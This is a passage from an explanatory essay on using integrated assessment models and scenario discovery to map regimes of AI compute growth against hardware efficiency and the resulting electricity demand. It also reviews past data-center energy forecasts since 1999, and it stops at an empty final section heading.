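# Mapping regimes instead of issuing point forecasts: what integrated assessment methods offer for forecasting AI compute and its energy use

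## Point forecasts, scenarios and regime maps

An integrated assessment model (IAM) is a computer model that links several systems, such as the economy, energy supply and the climate, so that a change in one affects the others. Researchers built the first IAMs mainly to study climate policy. For example, an IAM can calculate how a carbon tax makes coal power more expensive, so that utilities burn less coal and emissions fall. It can also calculate how some farmers respond by switching to energy crops, which changes food prices.

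People who use integrated assessment models often run a model many times under different assumptions and report which assumptions lead to which kind of outcome, instead of predicting one future. In 2026 researchers began to apply this approach to AI's electricity use. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) added AI computing to an existing energy model, ran it for the United States, and looked for the conditions under which growth in demand outweighs improvements in hardware, "rather than offering a single forecast".

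### Two kinds of integrated assessment model

Kim and colleagues used the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), a detailed process model that includes power plants, fuels, industries, crops and land, each with its own costs. It is also a "partial-equilibrium" model, which means it finds the prices at which supply meets demand in the markets it covers, but not in the whole economy. The user supplies population, economic growth and assumptions about technology, and the model solves one period after another up to a distant year. The result is a full set of accounts, down to how much gas or solar power a region uses. GCAM does not identify the best policy, but the user can learn what a policy does by adding it and running the model again.

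The best-known small cost-benefit model is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated Climate-Economy model, which the economist William Nordhaus developed in the early 1990s. Its short list of equations describes a single world economy in which production emits carbon dioxide, carbon dioxide warms the planet, and warming reduces production. A computer searches for the path of investment and emission cuts that gives the highest total welfare over time. Unlike GCAM, DICE therefore produces a recommendation, such as a carbon price for each year. DICE does not represent power stations, so it has no electricity supply to which an analyst could connect a data center.

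For AI, the right model depends on the question. A model like GCAM can be used to study whether data centers will strain the power supply, while a DICE-style model suits questions about how faster economic growth would change the balance between the costs and benefits of cutting emissions. Both kinds have explicit equations, so anyone who doubts an assumption can change it and see how the answer changes.

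### Four answers to one question

Suppose that a government asks how much electricity AI will use in 2035. It could receive four kinds of answer. (The numbers in the sample answers below are invented, since only their form matters here.)

A point forecast predicts a single value for a quantity at a given date, with or without an error range, such as "AI will use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2035." Planners like point forecasts because they can use them to size a power line. Actual point forecasts mostly stop at 2030 and give power, the rate at which equipment draws electricity, in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt running all year consumes 8.76 terawatt-hours. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* cites a RAND estimate that the world's AI data centers would need 68 GW by 2027 and up to 327 GW by 2030.

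A point forecast given without its assumptions is hard to interpret when it changes. In August 2025, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a utility-industry research body, and the research group Epoch AI expected US AI power capacity to rise from about 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030, according to T&D World's *EPRI, Epoch AI Joint Report Forecasts Surging Power Demand*. Eleven months later, Ostrovsky (2026) wrote in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI energy use* that US AI data centers could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continued. A reader with only these two figures cannot tell whether the later one reflects more chips, less efficient chips, or a different way of counting.

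A probabilistic forecast attaches chances to a range of values, such as a 90 percent chance that AI will use between 300 and 3,000 terawatt-hours in 2035. It shows the possible error better than a point forecast does, and others can score it afterwards. But the forecaster has to put a probability on everything that matters, including events with no track record. Koomey and Masanet argue in *Understanding AI Energy Use* that all effects of deploying AI are subject to deep uncertainty, which means that experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities of its inputs. They add that the effects of running AI systems, including electricity use, are usually the easiest to analyze. The case against using probabilities is therefore weaker for electricity use over the next two or three years than for AI's wider effects on the economy, but it becomes stronger for forecasts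 that extend toward 2035.

A scenario is an internally consistent description of what would happen under stated conditions, with no probability attached and no claim that it will happen. An example is "If companies keep building at today's pace and chips improve slowly, AI will use 2,500 terawatt-hours in 2035." In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026), each scenario fixes both how fast companies add AI data centers and how much more efficient all sites become. The study then computes many projection paths within each scenario and reports their average, with a shaded band around it. The band shows the spread among paths if the scenario's conditions hold. It doesn't account for how likely those conditions are, so it isn't a forecast range, though it is easily misread as one.

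Scenarios usually come in sets of three to five, and the reader learns little about what lies between them. A regime map fills that gap by showing which combinations of assumptions lead to which regime, a set of conditions under which a system behaves in one characteristic way, and where the boundary between regimes lies. With efficiency improving by 40 percent a year, for example, AI will use more electricity in 2035 than in 2025 if computing grows by more than 40 percent a year on average, and less if it grows more slowly. Nobody can read such a boundary off the equations of a large model, so analysts look for it with scenario discovery, a statistical search through thousands of model runs.

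The government in the example may reasonably find this last answer evasive, because it still has to decide how many power stations to approve, and a map alone will not settle that. But the map does give it a short list of quantities to watch, and a way to see whether two experts who disagree about 2035 differ in their assumptions about chips, their assumptions about demand, or only their arithmetic.

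### The break-even condition

For AI electricity the simplest regime map needs no large model, only an identity that Kim and colleagues place at the center of their work:

E = S × γ

E is the electricity that AI uses in a year. S is the computation performed, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that make up AI training and use. γ (gamma) is the energy intensity of compute, the electricity used per unit of computation. Kim and colleagues include the electricity used by chips, cooling, networking, storage and the other overheads of a data center.

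Let computation multiply by a factor *s* each year, and let efficiency improve by a factor *e*, so that γ next year equals γ this year divided by *e*. Then

E next year = (S × s) × (γ / e) = E × (s / e).

Electricity use is constant along the line *s* = *e*, which separates two regimes. In the demand-dominant regime (*s* > *e*), the amount of computing grows faster than the energy needed per unit of computing falls, so electricity use rises. In the efficiency-dominant regime (*s* < *e*), the amount of computing grows more slowly than the energy per unit falls, so electricity use falls.

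Growth this fast has to be calculated by dividing growth factors, because subtracting percentages, as people do with inflation and interest rates, works only when both are small. If computing grows by 230 percent and efficiency by 40 percent, electricity use rises by 136 percent (3.3 / 1.4 ≈ 2.36), not the 190 percent that subtraction gives.

### Where AI stands now

Researchers can estimate both factors from sales records and chip specifications. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. At that rate, capacity doubles every seven months. The group fitted an exponential trend to the chips that the major designers sold each quarter, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip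 by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's.

For efficiency, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a factor of 1.4, or a doubling every two years. Putting the two together,

3.3 / 1.4 ≈ 2.4.

The power that AI computing requires has thus been more than doubling each year, which puts AI well inside the demand-dominant regime. It stays in that regime across the confidence interval for computing growth, with power demand multiplying by 1.9 a year at the lower end and 2.9 at the upper end. To keep electricity use level while computing grows 3.3 times a year, hardware would have to become 3.3 times as efficient every year.

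Growth has since slowed. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for chips. Signs of a further slowdown were not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that total computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. Dividing 2.5 by 1.4 gives growth in power needs of about 1.8 times a year, so on the newer figures they double in about 14 months instead of 10, which leaves the regime unchanged.

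The efficiency figure is the less reliable of the two. It dates from October 2024, leaves out cooling and other overheads, and describes the leading chips of each year, whereas the identity requires the average over all the equipment in use. Epoch AI's sales table allows a rough check. At the start of 2022 Nvidia was selling the A100, rated at 400 watts for about a third of an H100's computing power, or some 1,270 watts per H100-equivalent. In the third quarter of 2025 its biggest seller was the B300, at about 550 watts per H100-equivalent. Efficiency therefore improved 2.3 times in three and a half years, or by a factor of 1.27 a year.

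A second check, based on whole sites, gives a higher estimate. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months. Those rates imply that computing per watt at the largest sites grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Rounding in the two doubling times alone allows a factor between 1.3 and 1.6, still well below 2.5.

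Epoch AI also estimates the level of power use, which cannot be derived from the growth rates. It calculated that all the AI chips sold up to the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State. It multiplied each chip's maximum rated power by the number sold, then multiplied the total by 2.5 to account for servers, networking, cooling and the rest of the building. The result measures capacity, the power needed if every chip ran at its maximum at the same time. Over a full year, 30 GW would come to about 260 terawatt-hours. Actual consumption must have been lower, because chips sit idle part of the time and some had not yet been installed. This affects the growth rates less, because if chips are busy for the same share of the time each year, that share cancels out when one year's figure is divided by another's.

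### What the identity leaves out

A point forecast from these figures depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. Starting from 30 GW at the end of 2025, growth of 2.4 times a year leads to about 2,200 GW at the end of 2030, and growth of 1.8 times a year to about 550 GW. Both rates are reasonable readings of the same sales data, and although the resulting forecasts differ by a factor of four, they fall in the same regime.

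Neither rate can continue to 2035. The world's power stations generate roughly 3,500 GW on average, and AI would need all of it by 2031 at the faster rate and by 2034 at the slower one. At least one of the trends will therefore break before the date in the government's question. The identity holds for any values of S and γ, so it cannot predict either of them, or when or why a trend will break.

The supply of chips currently seems to limit S more than demand does. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run AI models was growing 3.4 times a year. Demand for tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, appeared to be growing about tenfold a year, though these estimates are highly uncertain according to the essay. If these estimates are right, a modest fall in demand growth would leave S unchanged, while a shortage of chips,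 money or grid connections would lower it immediately. Money is a current constraint. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that capital spending by five of the largest technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow within months.

S and γ also affect each other, although the formula treats them as independent. When computing gets cheaper, people use more of it. Ostrovsky observes that savings from better software and hardware have so far gone into larger models, which are more capable and so attract more customers. Where this response is strong, improving γ also increases S, so varying γ while holding S fixed will overstate what efficiency can save. Models like GCAM are useful here because they compute S from incomes and prices.

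The growth rates of S and γ also depend on the unit of computation. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The difference came from getting more useful work out of each operation. If S is measured in FLOP, that gain does not affect γ and can only appear as a smaller S than the same work would otherwise have required. An analyst who measures S in tokens will find γ falling much faster and S rising much faster than one who uses FLOP. Both will get the same E, provided that neither uses a growth rate taken from the other.

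Even with these gaps, we can use the identity to map possible outcomes for 2035. The table shows power capacity at the end of 2035 for different average growth rates, starting from 30 GW at the end of 2025.

| Computing grows each year by a factor of | Efficiency improves 1.2 times a year | Efficiency improves 1.4 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 30 GW | 6 GW |
| 1.4 | 140 GW | 30 GW |
| 1.6 | 530 GW | 110 GW |
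| 2.0 | 5,000 GW | 1,060 GW |

The boundary runs through the two cells that still show 30 GW. Both columns assume a sharper slowdown than their growth factors suggest, because those factors are averages over a decade that began with computing growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Efficiency gains of 1.4 times a year multiply to a factor of 29 over ten years. Computing growing at 2.5 times a year would reach that factor before the end of 2029. For AI to need less power in 2035 than in 2025, computing would therefore have to stop growing altogether within about four years of the starting date, and efficiency would have to keep improving at its present pace for another six years.

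A less drastic change is enough to switch the regime. If growth in computing slowed to 30 percent a year in the early 2030s while efficiency kept gaining 40 percent, AI's electricity use would start to fall. The regime in 2035 depends only on these two rates in that year, not on the whole path since 2025, which determines the level of electricity use.

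## How energy modelers map regimes with thousands of GCAM runs

A single division gives the boundary between rising and falling AI electricity use. But in GCAM, hundreds of assumptions affect each other through prices, so energy modelers have to look for regimes by searching through thousands of runs, a method called scenario discovery.

### What one run calculates

GCAM divides the world into 32 energy regions and moves forward in steps of five years, each time balancing supply and demand in every market from rice to solar power. Calvin, Patel and colleagues (2019), in *GCAM v5.1*, take natural gas as an example. At a trial price, GCAM adds up the gas that power stations, homes, fertilizer plants and other users would buy, and the gas that producers would extract. If buyers want more than producers offer, the price has to rise. But dearer gas also makes electricity dearer and sends some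 buyers to coal, so a correction in one market upsets others, and GCAM has to solve them all together. In mathematical terms, it looks for a list of prices *p* such that

demand(*p*) − supply(*p*) = 0 in every market.

The Joint Global Change Research Institute (JGCRI), which develops GCAM, describes the search in *GCAM Solver*, part of the documentation for an older version. The first method, bisection, repeatedly halves the range in which each price could lie. It gets close to the answer quickly but doesn't reliably reach it. The second, Broyden's method, estimates how the gap between demand and supply in each market responds to each price, then adjusts the prices together until the gaps are negligible.

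Buyers in GCAM do not all choose the cheapest option. The market share of technology *i* is

share of *i* = α<sub>i</sub> c<sub>i</sub><sup>k</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> α<sub>j</sub> c<sub>j</sub><sup>k</sup>

where *c* is cost, α is a weight that makes the model reproduce past market shares, and *k* is an exponent that the modelers set, negative when options compete on cost. Suppose two kinds of power plant have equal weights and produce electricity at $50 and $60 per megawatt-hour. With *k* = −3 the cheaper plant gets 63 percent of the market, and with *k* = −10 it gets 86 percent. The exponent stands in for local conditions, habits and chance, which the model leaves out.

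After solving one period, GCAM carries its power stations, depleted gas fields and emissions over into the next. Investors in the model know only current prices. In the version that Calvin and colleagues describe, changes in the energy system do not affect population or GDP.

### Designing the ensemble

One GCAM run produces one scenario, so mapping regimes takes an ensemble, a large set of runs under different assumptions. Modelers must decide what to vary across the runs and what to record from each. JGCRI's *Experimental Design*, a guide to building GCAM ensembles, recommends sorting these choices with a scheme called XLRM. The examples here apply XLRM to AI electricity.

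- X stands for exogenous uncertainties, the inputs that nobody in the study controls, such as how fast computing grows.
- L stands for policy levers, such as a rule that new data centers must pay for their own power plants.
- R stands for the relationships in the model, here the equations that turn computing into electricity demand and electricity demand into prices.
- M stands for the measures of performance, such as the price of electricity in 2035.

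The R step can rule out a study at the outset, because a model without the relevant link cannot answer the question no matter how many times it is run. Kim and colleagues had to add computing to GCAM before they could vary anything about AI. For the X list, the guide suggests inputs that earlier studies found important, that researchers have neglected, or that affect many systems at once, such as population.

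Modelers then give each input a range, usually from published estimates, using either the extremes or the most common values. Physics limits some ranges, and others are limited because competing options have to share a fixed total. An input that varies only slightly across the ensemble will look unimportant, even if the real quantity could vary a great deal.

The last design choice is which combinations of input values to run. A full factorial design runs every combination of the chosen values, so the number of runs grows quickly. Twelve inputs need 4,096 runs with two values each and 531,441 with three. A Latin hypercube avoids this growth. For 1,000 runs, the modeler divides each input's range into 1,000 equal slices and arranges the runs so that each slice of each input is used exactly once. Every input then takes 1,000 different values, although the runs cover only a tiny fraction of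 the possible combinations. A Sobol sequence spreads the runs evenly by placing each new one in a gap left by the earlier ones.

Unlike the sparser designs, a full factorial design lets modelers compare runs that differ in a single input, so they can measure that input's effect directly under every combination of the others.

Time also limits the size of an ensemble. JGCRI warns that input data go out of date during the runs and the analysis. This limit is tight for AI, because the latest figure for yearly growth in computing fell from a factor of 3.3 to 2.6 between January and November 2026.

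### Searching for the rule

After the runs finish, the modelers mark the ones of interest, usually by setting a threshold on one output. They then look for a short description of the inputs that produced those runs. The most common tool for this is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), according to *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026).

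PRIM looks for a box, meaning a set of limits on the inputs such as "population above 9 billion and solar costs below $30". It starts with a box that contains every run, tries cutting a thin slice off each side in turn, and keeps the cut that most increases the share of interesting runs among those left. It repeats this step, called peeling, and then moves the boundaries back out wherever it cut away too much, which is called pasting. The method is "patient" because thin slices limit the effect of any single cut. Often a second, different set of conditions leads to the same outcome. To find it, the analyst removes the runs inside the first box and repeats the search on the rest, a stage that the online methods guide Uncertain Futures calls covering.

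Two numbers describe how good a box is:

density = interesting runs in the box / all runs in the box

coverage = interesting runs in the box / all interesting runs in the ensemble

Density measures what share of the runs that fit the rule have the outcome, and coverage measures what share of the runs with the outcome fit the rule. Loosening the rule's conditions usually raises coverage and lowers density. A third criterion, interpretability, has no formula, but a rule with two conditions is more useful to a minister than one with nine.

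A small ensemble of 12 runs shows the procedure. Computing grows by a factor of 1.1, 1.4, 2.0 or 3.3 a year, and efficiency by 1.0, 1.2 or 1.4. Each run applies the identity from the previous section to one combination of these factors. The runs of interest are those in which electricity use grows at least 26 percent a year, enough to double within three years. The table gives the yearly growth factor of electricity use, with these runs in bold.

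| Computing grows each year by a factor of | Efficiency constant (1.0) | Efficiency improves 1.2 times | Efficiency improves 1.4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.10 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 1.4 | **1.40** | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | **2.00** | **1.67** | **1.43** |
| 3.3 | **3.30** | **2.75** | **2.36** |

Seven of the 12 runs are of interest, so the starting box has a density of 7/12 and a coverage of 7/7. With so few runs, the thinnest slice that can be cut is a whole row or column. Cutting the top row removes three uninteresting runs and raises the density to 7/9. Every other cut gives a lower density, such as 5/8 for the right-hand column. The next best cut removes the row for 1.4, leaving the six runs in which computing grows by a factor of at least 2.0 a year. All six are of interest, so the density is 6/6. The coverage falls to 6/7 because the box now misses the run with slow computing growth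 and no efficiency gains.

An analyst could stop one step earlier and accept the rule "computing grows at least 1.4 times a year", which has full coverage and a density of 7/9. A grid operator who fears missing a surge in demand would prefer this rule for its higher coverage, while an investor who needs to be sure of the surge would prefer the narrower rule for its higher density. Adding a second box to the narrower rule to capture the missed run would bring both measures to 100 percent but make the rule more complicated.

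The rule also only approximates the real boundary, which is the line where computing growth divided by efficiency growth equals 1.26. That line runs diagonally across the table, but PRIM can only cut parallel to the table's sides. If efficiency improves 1.4 times a year, computing growth of 1.8 is enough to double electricity use within three years, but the grid has no row between 1.4 and 2.0 that could show this.

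One variant of PRIM deals with slanted boundaries by rotating the inputs before cutting, but this makes the rules harder to explain. Ter Horst and colleagues tested a method that draws slanted cuts directly and found that it did no better than PRIM or CART (Classification and Regression Trees), an older method that repeatedly splits the runs in two. In the miniature example, the simplest remedy is to search on the ratio of the two growth rates, which yields a perfect rule. The analyst can do this only because the equation is known beforehand, unlike in GCAM.

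The share of runs that fall in a regime depends on which input values the analyst chose, so it isn't a probability. If the table had used a growth factor of 1.2 instead of 3.3, four of the 12 runs would have been of interest instead of seven, but the boundary would be in the same place. Climate researchers have long disagreed about whether modelers should attach probabilities to their scenarios.

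### Three GCAM ensembles

The largest of three well-documented GCAM studies is Lamontagne, Reed and colleagues (2018), *Large Ensemble Analytic Framework for Consequence-Driven Discovery of Climate Change Scenarios*. The researchers split the five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, climate research's standard storylines about the coming century, into six groups of assumptions: population and GDP, energy demand, farming and land use, fossil fuel costs, the cost of low-carbon energy, and carbon capture. Four groups had five versions each, one had three and one had two, which gives 3,750 combinations. They ran each combination under nine carbon dioxide pricing schemes, for a total of 33,750 runs.

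The modelers then looked at what makes cutting emissions expensive. Among runs that ended the century with moderate warming (an extra 4.5 watts of trapped heat per square meter of the Earth's surface), they picked the 100 with the highest costs. All 100 used the population and income assumptions from the storyline in which 12.7 billion people, most of them poor, live on Earth in 2100, and 96 also used that storyline's low farm yields. Feeding so many people from poor harvests takes a lot of new farmland. Clearing that land releases carbon dioxide, which the energy system has to make up for with more expensive cuts.

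The rule changed for somewhat greater warming. The expensive runs now combined the low farm yields of one storyline with the fast-growing incomes of another, because richer people eat more meat. None of the five standard storylines contains that combination, so a study limited to them would have missed it. Lamontagne and colleagues also found that lasting poverty in Africa holds down emissions when there is no carbon price, because poor people use little energy, but raises the cost of cutting emissions when there is one. A regime map is therefore valid only for the outcome and policies it was made for.

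*Scenario Discovery Analysis of Drivers of Solar and Wind Energy Transitions* (Woodard, Snyder and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler design to find out what leads to a high share of wind and solar energy by 2050. The researchers gave 12 inputs a high and a low value each, which allows 4,096 combinations, and generated a dataset of about that size. The costs of wind and solar technology, including storage, mattered most, both worldwide and in most regions. In a few regions, the outcome depended heavily on other inputs, such as the cost of carbon capture, population and income, or fossil fuel prices. The researchers also identified four combinations of inputs that lead to high shares of wind and solar, with different effects on water use and air pollution. A point forecast of the wind and solar share would hide how much two worlds with the same share in 2050 may differ in other ways.

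Holmes, Jensen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Emulating the Global Change Analysis Model with Deep Learning* that using only high and low values may miss interesting outcomes that occur only in between. They let nine of the 12 inputs vary continuously and drew 4,096 runs from a Latin hypercube. They used most of these runs to train a neural network that predicts 22,528 of GCAM's outputs at least a thousand times faster than GCAM itself. On runs not used in training, its predictions had a median R² of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match. It was less accurate about how strongly each output responds to each input, where the agreement was 0.81. The second figure matters more for mapping regimes, because the boundaries depend on those responses. The network is still useful for choosing which GCAM runs to do. Snyder, Hutchinson and colleagues note in *Uncertainty exploration with GCAM* that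 scenario discovery can waste much of its effort on inputs that turn out not to matter.

The third study, *Large Ensemble Exploration of Global Energy Transitions Under National Emissions Pledges* (Wessel, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), varied 11 factors across 5,760 runs. One factor was whether countries keep their climate pledges. Another was how strongly policy rewards storing carbon in forests and soils. This second factor applied only in runs where countries keep their pledges, so 3,840 runs include the pledges and 1,920 do not.

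They used a random forest instead of PRIM. A random forest combines many decision trees and ranks the inputs by how much each one improves the prediction of an outcome. It covers the whole range of outcomes and needs no threshold, but it ranks causes without drawing a boundary. For the world electricity price in 2050, the pledges ranked first, investment risk second, and the cost of wind and solar power third. Investment risk here means whether lenders charge more for clean energy projects in countries with weak institutions. In the runs where countries kept their pledges and electricity still cost less than the ensemble average, investment risk was equal everywhere and wind and solar costs were low or medium. This result comes close to a regime map in the strict sense.

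The full factorial design also let Wessel and colleagues compare pairs of runs that differed only in investment risk. Among the runs with pledges, higher risk raised the electricity price in every pair. The increase varied widely and was much larger in about a tenth of the pairs than in the rest. The researchers plotted these differences as cumulative curves and warned that the curves do not represent probabilities.

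The three studies used versions of the same model but found different main causes. The first found farming and population, the second technology costs, and the third pledges and investment risk. These findings don't contradict each other, because the studies examined different outcomes. But each list of causes also reflects what the researchers chose to vary. Investment risk could not have appeared as a cause in the first study, because it was not among the six groups of assumptions.

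### What thousands of runs have in common

All runs in an ensemble share the same equations, so they explore uncertainty about the inputs (parametric uncertainty) but not about the equations themselves (structural uncertainty). According to *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues, 2026), most energy studies that explore uncertainty explore only the parametric kind. Inputs can be changed by editing a data file, but changing the equations often means rewriting the model. Comparing several models helps, though they can have the same gaps if their builders share the same habits.

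Some of GCAM's structural choices matter for modeling AI. Because supply equals demand in every market, a shortage appears in GCAM as a higher price and never as a data center waiting three years for a grid connection. The five-year steps suit power stations, which last for decades, but AI computing that grows 2.6 times a year multiplies by almost 120 from one step to the next. Because GDP is fixed in advance, GCAM can't represent AI speeding up economic growth and so increasing energy demand. Sampling more runs wouldn't reveal whether these choices affect the result, because they are the same in every run.

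Failed runs are another weakness. In the 2018 study, GCAM found no solution for 624 of the 33,750 runs. It also failed when the researchers tried to limit warming to a moderate level in the storyline with 12.7 billion people, which they took as a sign of how difficult that would be. Wessel and colleagues wanted to include a case without carbon capture or machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, but most runs with pledges then became impossible to solve, so they raised the cost of the machines instead. The missing runs thus tend to be the ones with the harshest conditions, and a map drawn from the rest can make the dangerous regime look smaller than it is.

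Wessel and colleagues also state that their ensemble includes no disruptive inventions or sudden shocks. This is a serious omission for AI forecasts. Solar power shows how much one surprise can matter. Elder and colleagues recall that it was largely absent from energy models' projections around 2000, but planners now build systems around it.

### Diagnosis instead of projection

Elder and colleagues argue from such limits that energy models are unreliable as predictors and cannot justifiably be used to tell a society what to do, but that they are good at showing how a system works. They base part of their case on a demonstration about central scenarios, the "best guess" runs in which every input takes its middle value.

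The more uncertain inputs modelers include, the less the central scenario resembles the others. Suppose that each input can be low, central or high, with equal probability, and that these values are numbered 0, 0.5 and 1. With one input, one in three scenarios is the central one. With two inputs it is one in nine, and with 12 it is one in 531,441. If each input is an axis, the average distance from the center also grows, from 0.33 with one input to 0.54 with two, 0.68 with three and 4.08 with a hundred.

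An extreme value also becomes more likely as the number of inputs grows. If the inputs are normally distributed, 15 of them give an even chance that at least one lies more than two standard deviations from its mean, and 250 give an even chance that at least one lies more than three away.

The arithmetic is right, but it describes the inputs, not the results. If an outcome is the sum of many independent inputs, high and low values largely cancel, and most runs end up fairly near the central result even though hardly any have central values for every input. Elder and colleagues acknowledge that their example is highly simplified, that real uncertainties are often correlated, and that a model may not respond to some of them. The central run is most misleading when a few inputs dominate or reinforce each other, as with AI electricity use, where two growth rates determine the total and their effects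 compound every year.

Elder and colleagues want modelers to look for explanations that people can test without the model, rather than produce projections. They contrast two ways of reporting the same invented result. The predictive version is that policies to reduce investment risk would increase onshore wind capacity by 20 to 50 percent. The diagnostic version is that such policies lower interest rates, which makes wind farms cheaper to build. Bankers can check the diagnostic version against their own experience, and a wrong turbine price in the model wouldn't make it false.

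To reach such explanations, modelers have to try to disprove their own results. Elder and colleagues list five possibilities to test: the result may come from a programming error, one choice of input data, or one way of representing the system; it may have no counterpart in the real world; or a different explanation may fit equally well. An ensemble mainly tests the choice of input data. Scenario discovery finds the conditions that accompany an outcome, but someone still has to work out why they do. The 2018 study did this for its expensive runs. An agronomist who doesn't know GCAM can judge whether population growth and poor harvests would lead farmers to clear forests.

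The weakness of the proposal is that explanations seldom include quantities. A government deciding how much to spend on loan guarantees already suspects that they will help wind power, and needs to know by how much. Elder and colleagues concede that officials often want clear recommendations quickly and that modelers can't always follow these principles. Ensembles do give a range of effect sizes, as in the comparison of investment risks, but that range depends on the equations that all the runs share. Planners who use that range need evidence from outside the model that those equations are roughly right.

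## Data center electricity since 2000: two regimes and the forecasts that missed them

The history of data centers provides some evidence from outside the models. These buildings house servers and the equipment that cools and connects them. Their electricity use grew fast in the early 2000s, hardly grew in the 2010s, and is now growing fast again. Forecasters made predictions throughout, so we can check whether the two regimes occur in reality and whether point forecasts predicted the switch between them.

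### The forecast of 1999

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* magazine that the internet used 290 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, about 8 percent of US electricity. Including all other computers and chips, they estimated 13 percent. They thought it reasonable to project that half the grid would power the digital economy within a decade.

*Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprinted the article with the first replies. Huber and Mills argued that demand for computing was growing faster than chip efficiency, which is a claim about regimes. Amory Lovins, who studied energy efficiency, replied that experts had long speculated about whether usage or efficiency would grow faster, and that it was increasingly likely to be efficiency.

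The biggest problem was the starting value. Huber and Mills assumed that a typical PC and its accessories needed 1,000 watts. Researchers from government and industry replied that a PC and monitor used about 150 watts, and that an office PC with its monitor and printer averaged only 60 watts over a year, because people switch machines off. In December 1999 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, published *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'*, which cut the estimate of the internet's electricity use by a factor of about eight, to about 1 percent of the US total. Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, estimated that all office, telecommunications and network equipment, including its manufacture, used about 3 percent. He also pointed out that growth in US electricity sales had slowed since 1995, from 2.6 to 2.1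 percent a year, although an internet boom on the scale Mills described should have sped it up.

An error in the starting value of an extrapolation carries through to the end. A rise from 13 to 50 percent of US electricity is a 3.8-fold increase, and the same increase from Koomey's 3 percent would have ended below 12 percent.

Huber and Mills were less wrong about the direction. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) says that data center electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, so demand in that part of the digital economy did grow faster than efficiency for some years. But the doubling brought US data centers to only 61 TWh in 2006, or 1.5 percent of the country's electricity, which shows that a forecaster can identify the regime correctly and still be far off on the amount.

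### Eight flat years

Growth then slowed. According to WRI, an environmental research institute, data center electricity use rose 90 percent from 2000 to 2005, 24 percent from 2005 to 2009, and hardly at all from then until 2018. The standard account of the flat period is *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), by Eric Masanet, Arman Shehabi and colleagues. Koomey (2020), a co-author, summarized its main numbers in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*. The world's data centers used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, an increase of 6 percent, while their computing output, measured in "compute instances" (virtual machines running on physical servers), grew 6.5-fold.

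Computing grew by 26.4 percent a year and efficiency by 25.5 percent, so data centers spent these years almost exactly on the break-even boundary between the two regimes. Modestly faster growth in computing or slower gains in efficiency would have ended the plateau. If efficiency had improved by only 15 percent a year, electricity use would have doubled in about seven years.

Much of the gain came from virtualization, software that lets one physical server do the work of several. This saves electricity because older servers drew nearly as much power when idle as when busy. The number of physical servers rose by only 30 percent, so each unit of work needed about a fifth as many servers. Companies also moved their computing from office server rooms to hyperscale sites, very large data centers run by firms such as Google and Amazon, which keep servers busier and cool them more efficiently. Power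 usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches the computing equipment, fell by 25 percent. The energy intensity of servers fell by a factor of four, and storage drives used just over a tenth as much energy per terabyte. These gains overlap, since a faster server also reduces the number of servers needed. Multiplying them would give a more than twentyfold improvement, but the overall gain was about sixfold.

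Some of these savings cannot be repeated. PUE cannot fall below 1, and a company can close a half-empty server room only once. Masanet and his co-authors calculated that the remaining efficiency measures could hold electricity use roughly level for one more doubling of computing. They did not say when that doubling would come, but at the growth rate of the 2010s it would have taken three years, until about 2021. Their statement was a small regime map, since it gave the condition under which the plateau could last and left open whether that condition would hold.

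The plateau is less certain than these figures suggest, because it rests on one group's count of equipment and estimate of the power it draws. For 2020, *How much energy do data centers use?* cites estimates of 196 TWh from Masanet's group and 400 TWh from Ralph Hintemann's, and treats both groups as credible.

Forecasters who extrapolated during the flat years mostly overshot. They started from a base year and applied an assumed growth rate or an indicator of demand such as internet traffic. Shehabi and colleagues classify the projections that Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler published in 2015 as extrapolations of this kind. Traffic through data centers rose 11-fold from 2010 to 2018, so anyone who tied electricity use to traffic had to estimate the efficiency gain almost exactly. Quartz's *How much energy do data centers really use?* cites a prominent 2017 estimate that data centers could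 use more than a fifth of the world's energy by 2030.

Masanet and his co-authors criticized several analyses for claiming that data centers' energy use had doubled in the past decade and would triple or quadruple in the next. Their evidence contradicts the first claim, but the second now looks more accurate. Quadrupling from 205 TWh gives 820 TWh, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) now projects about 950 TWh for 2030. Electricity use did grow, but AI chips account for much of that growth, so Masanet and his co-authors were right that rising traffic didn't have to increase it.

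### The end of the plateau

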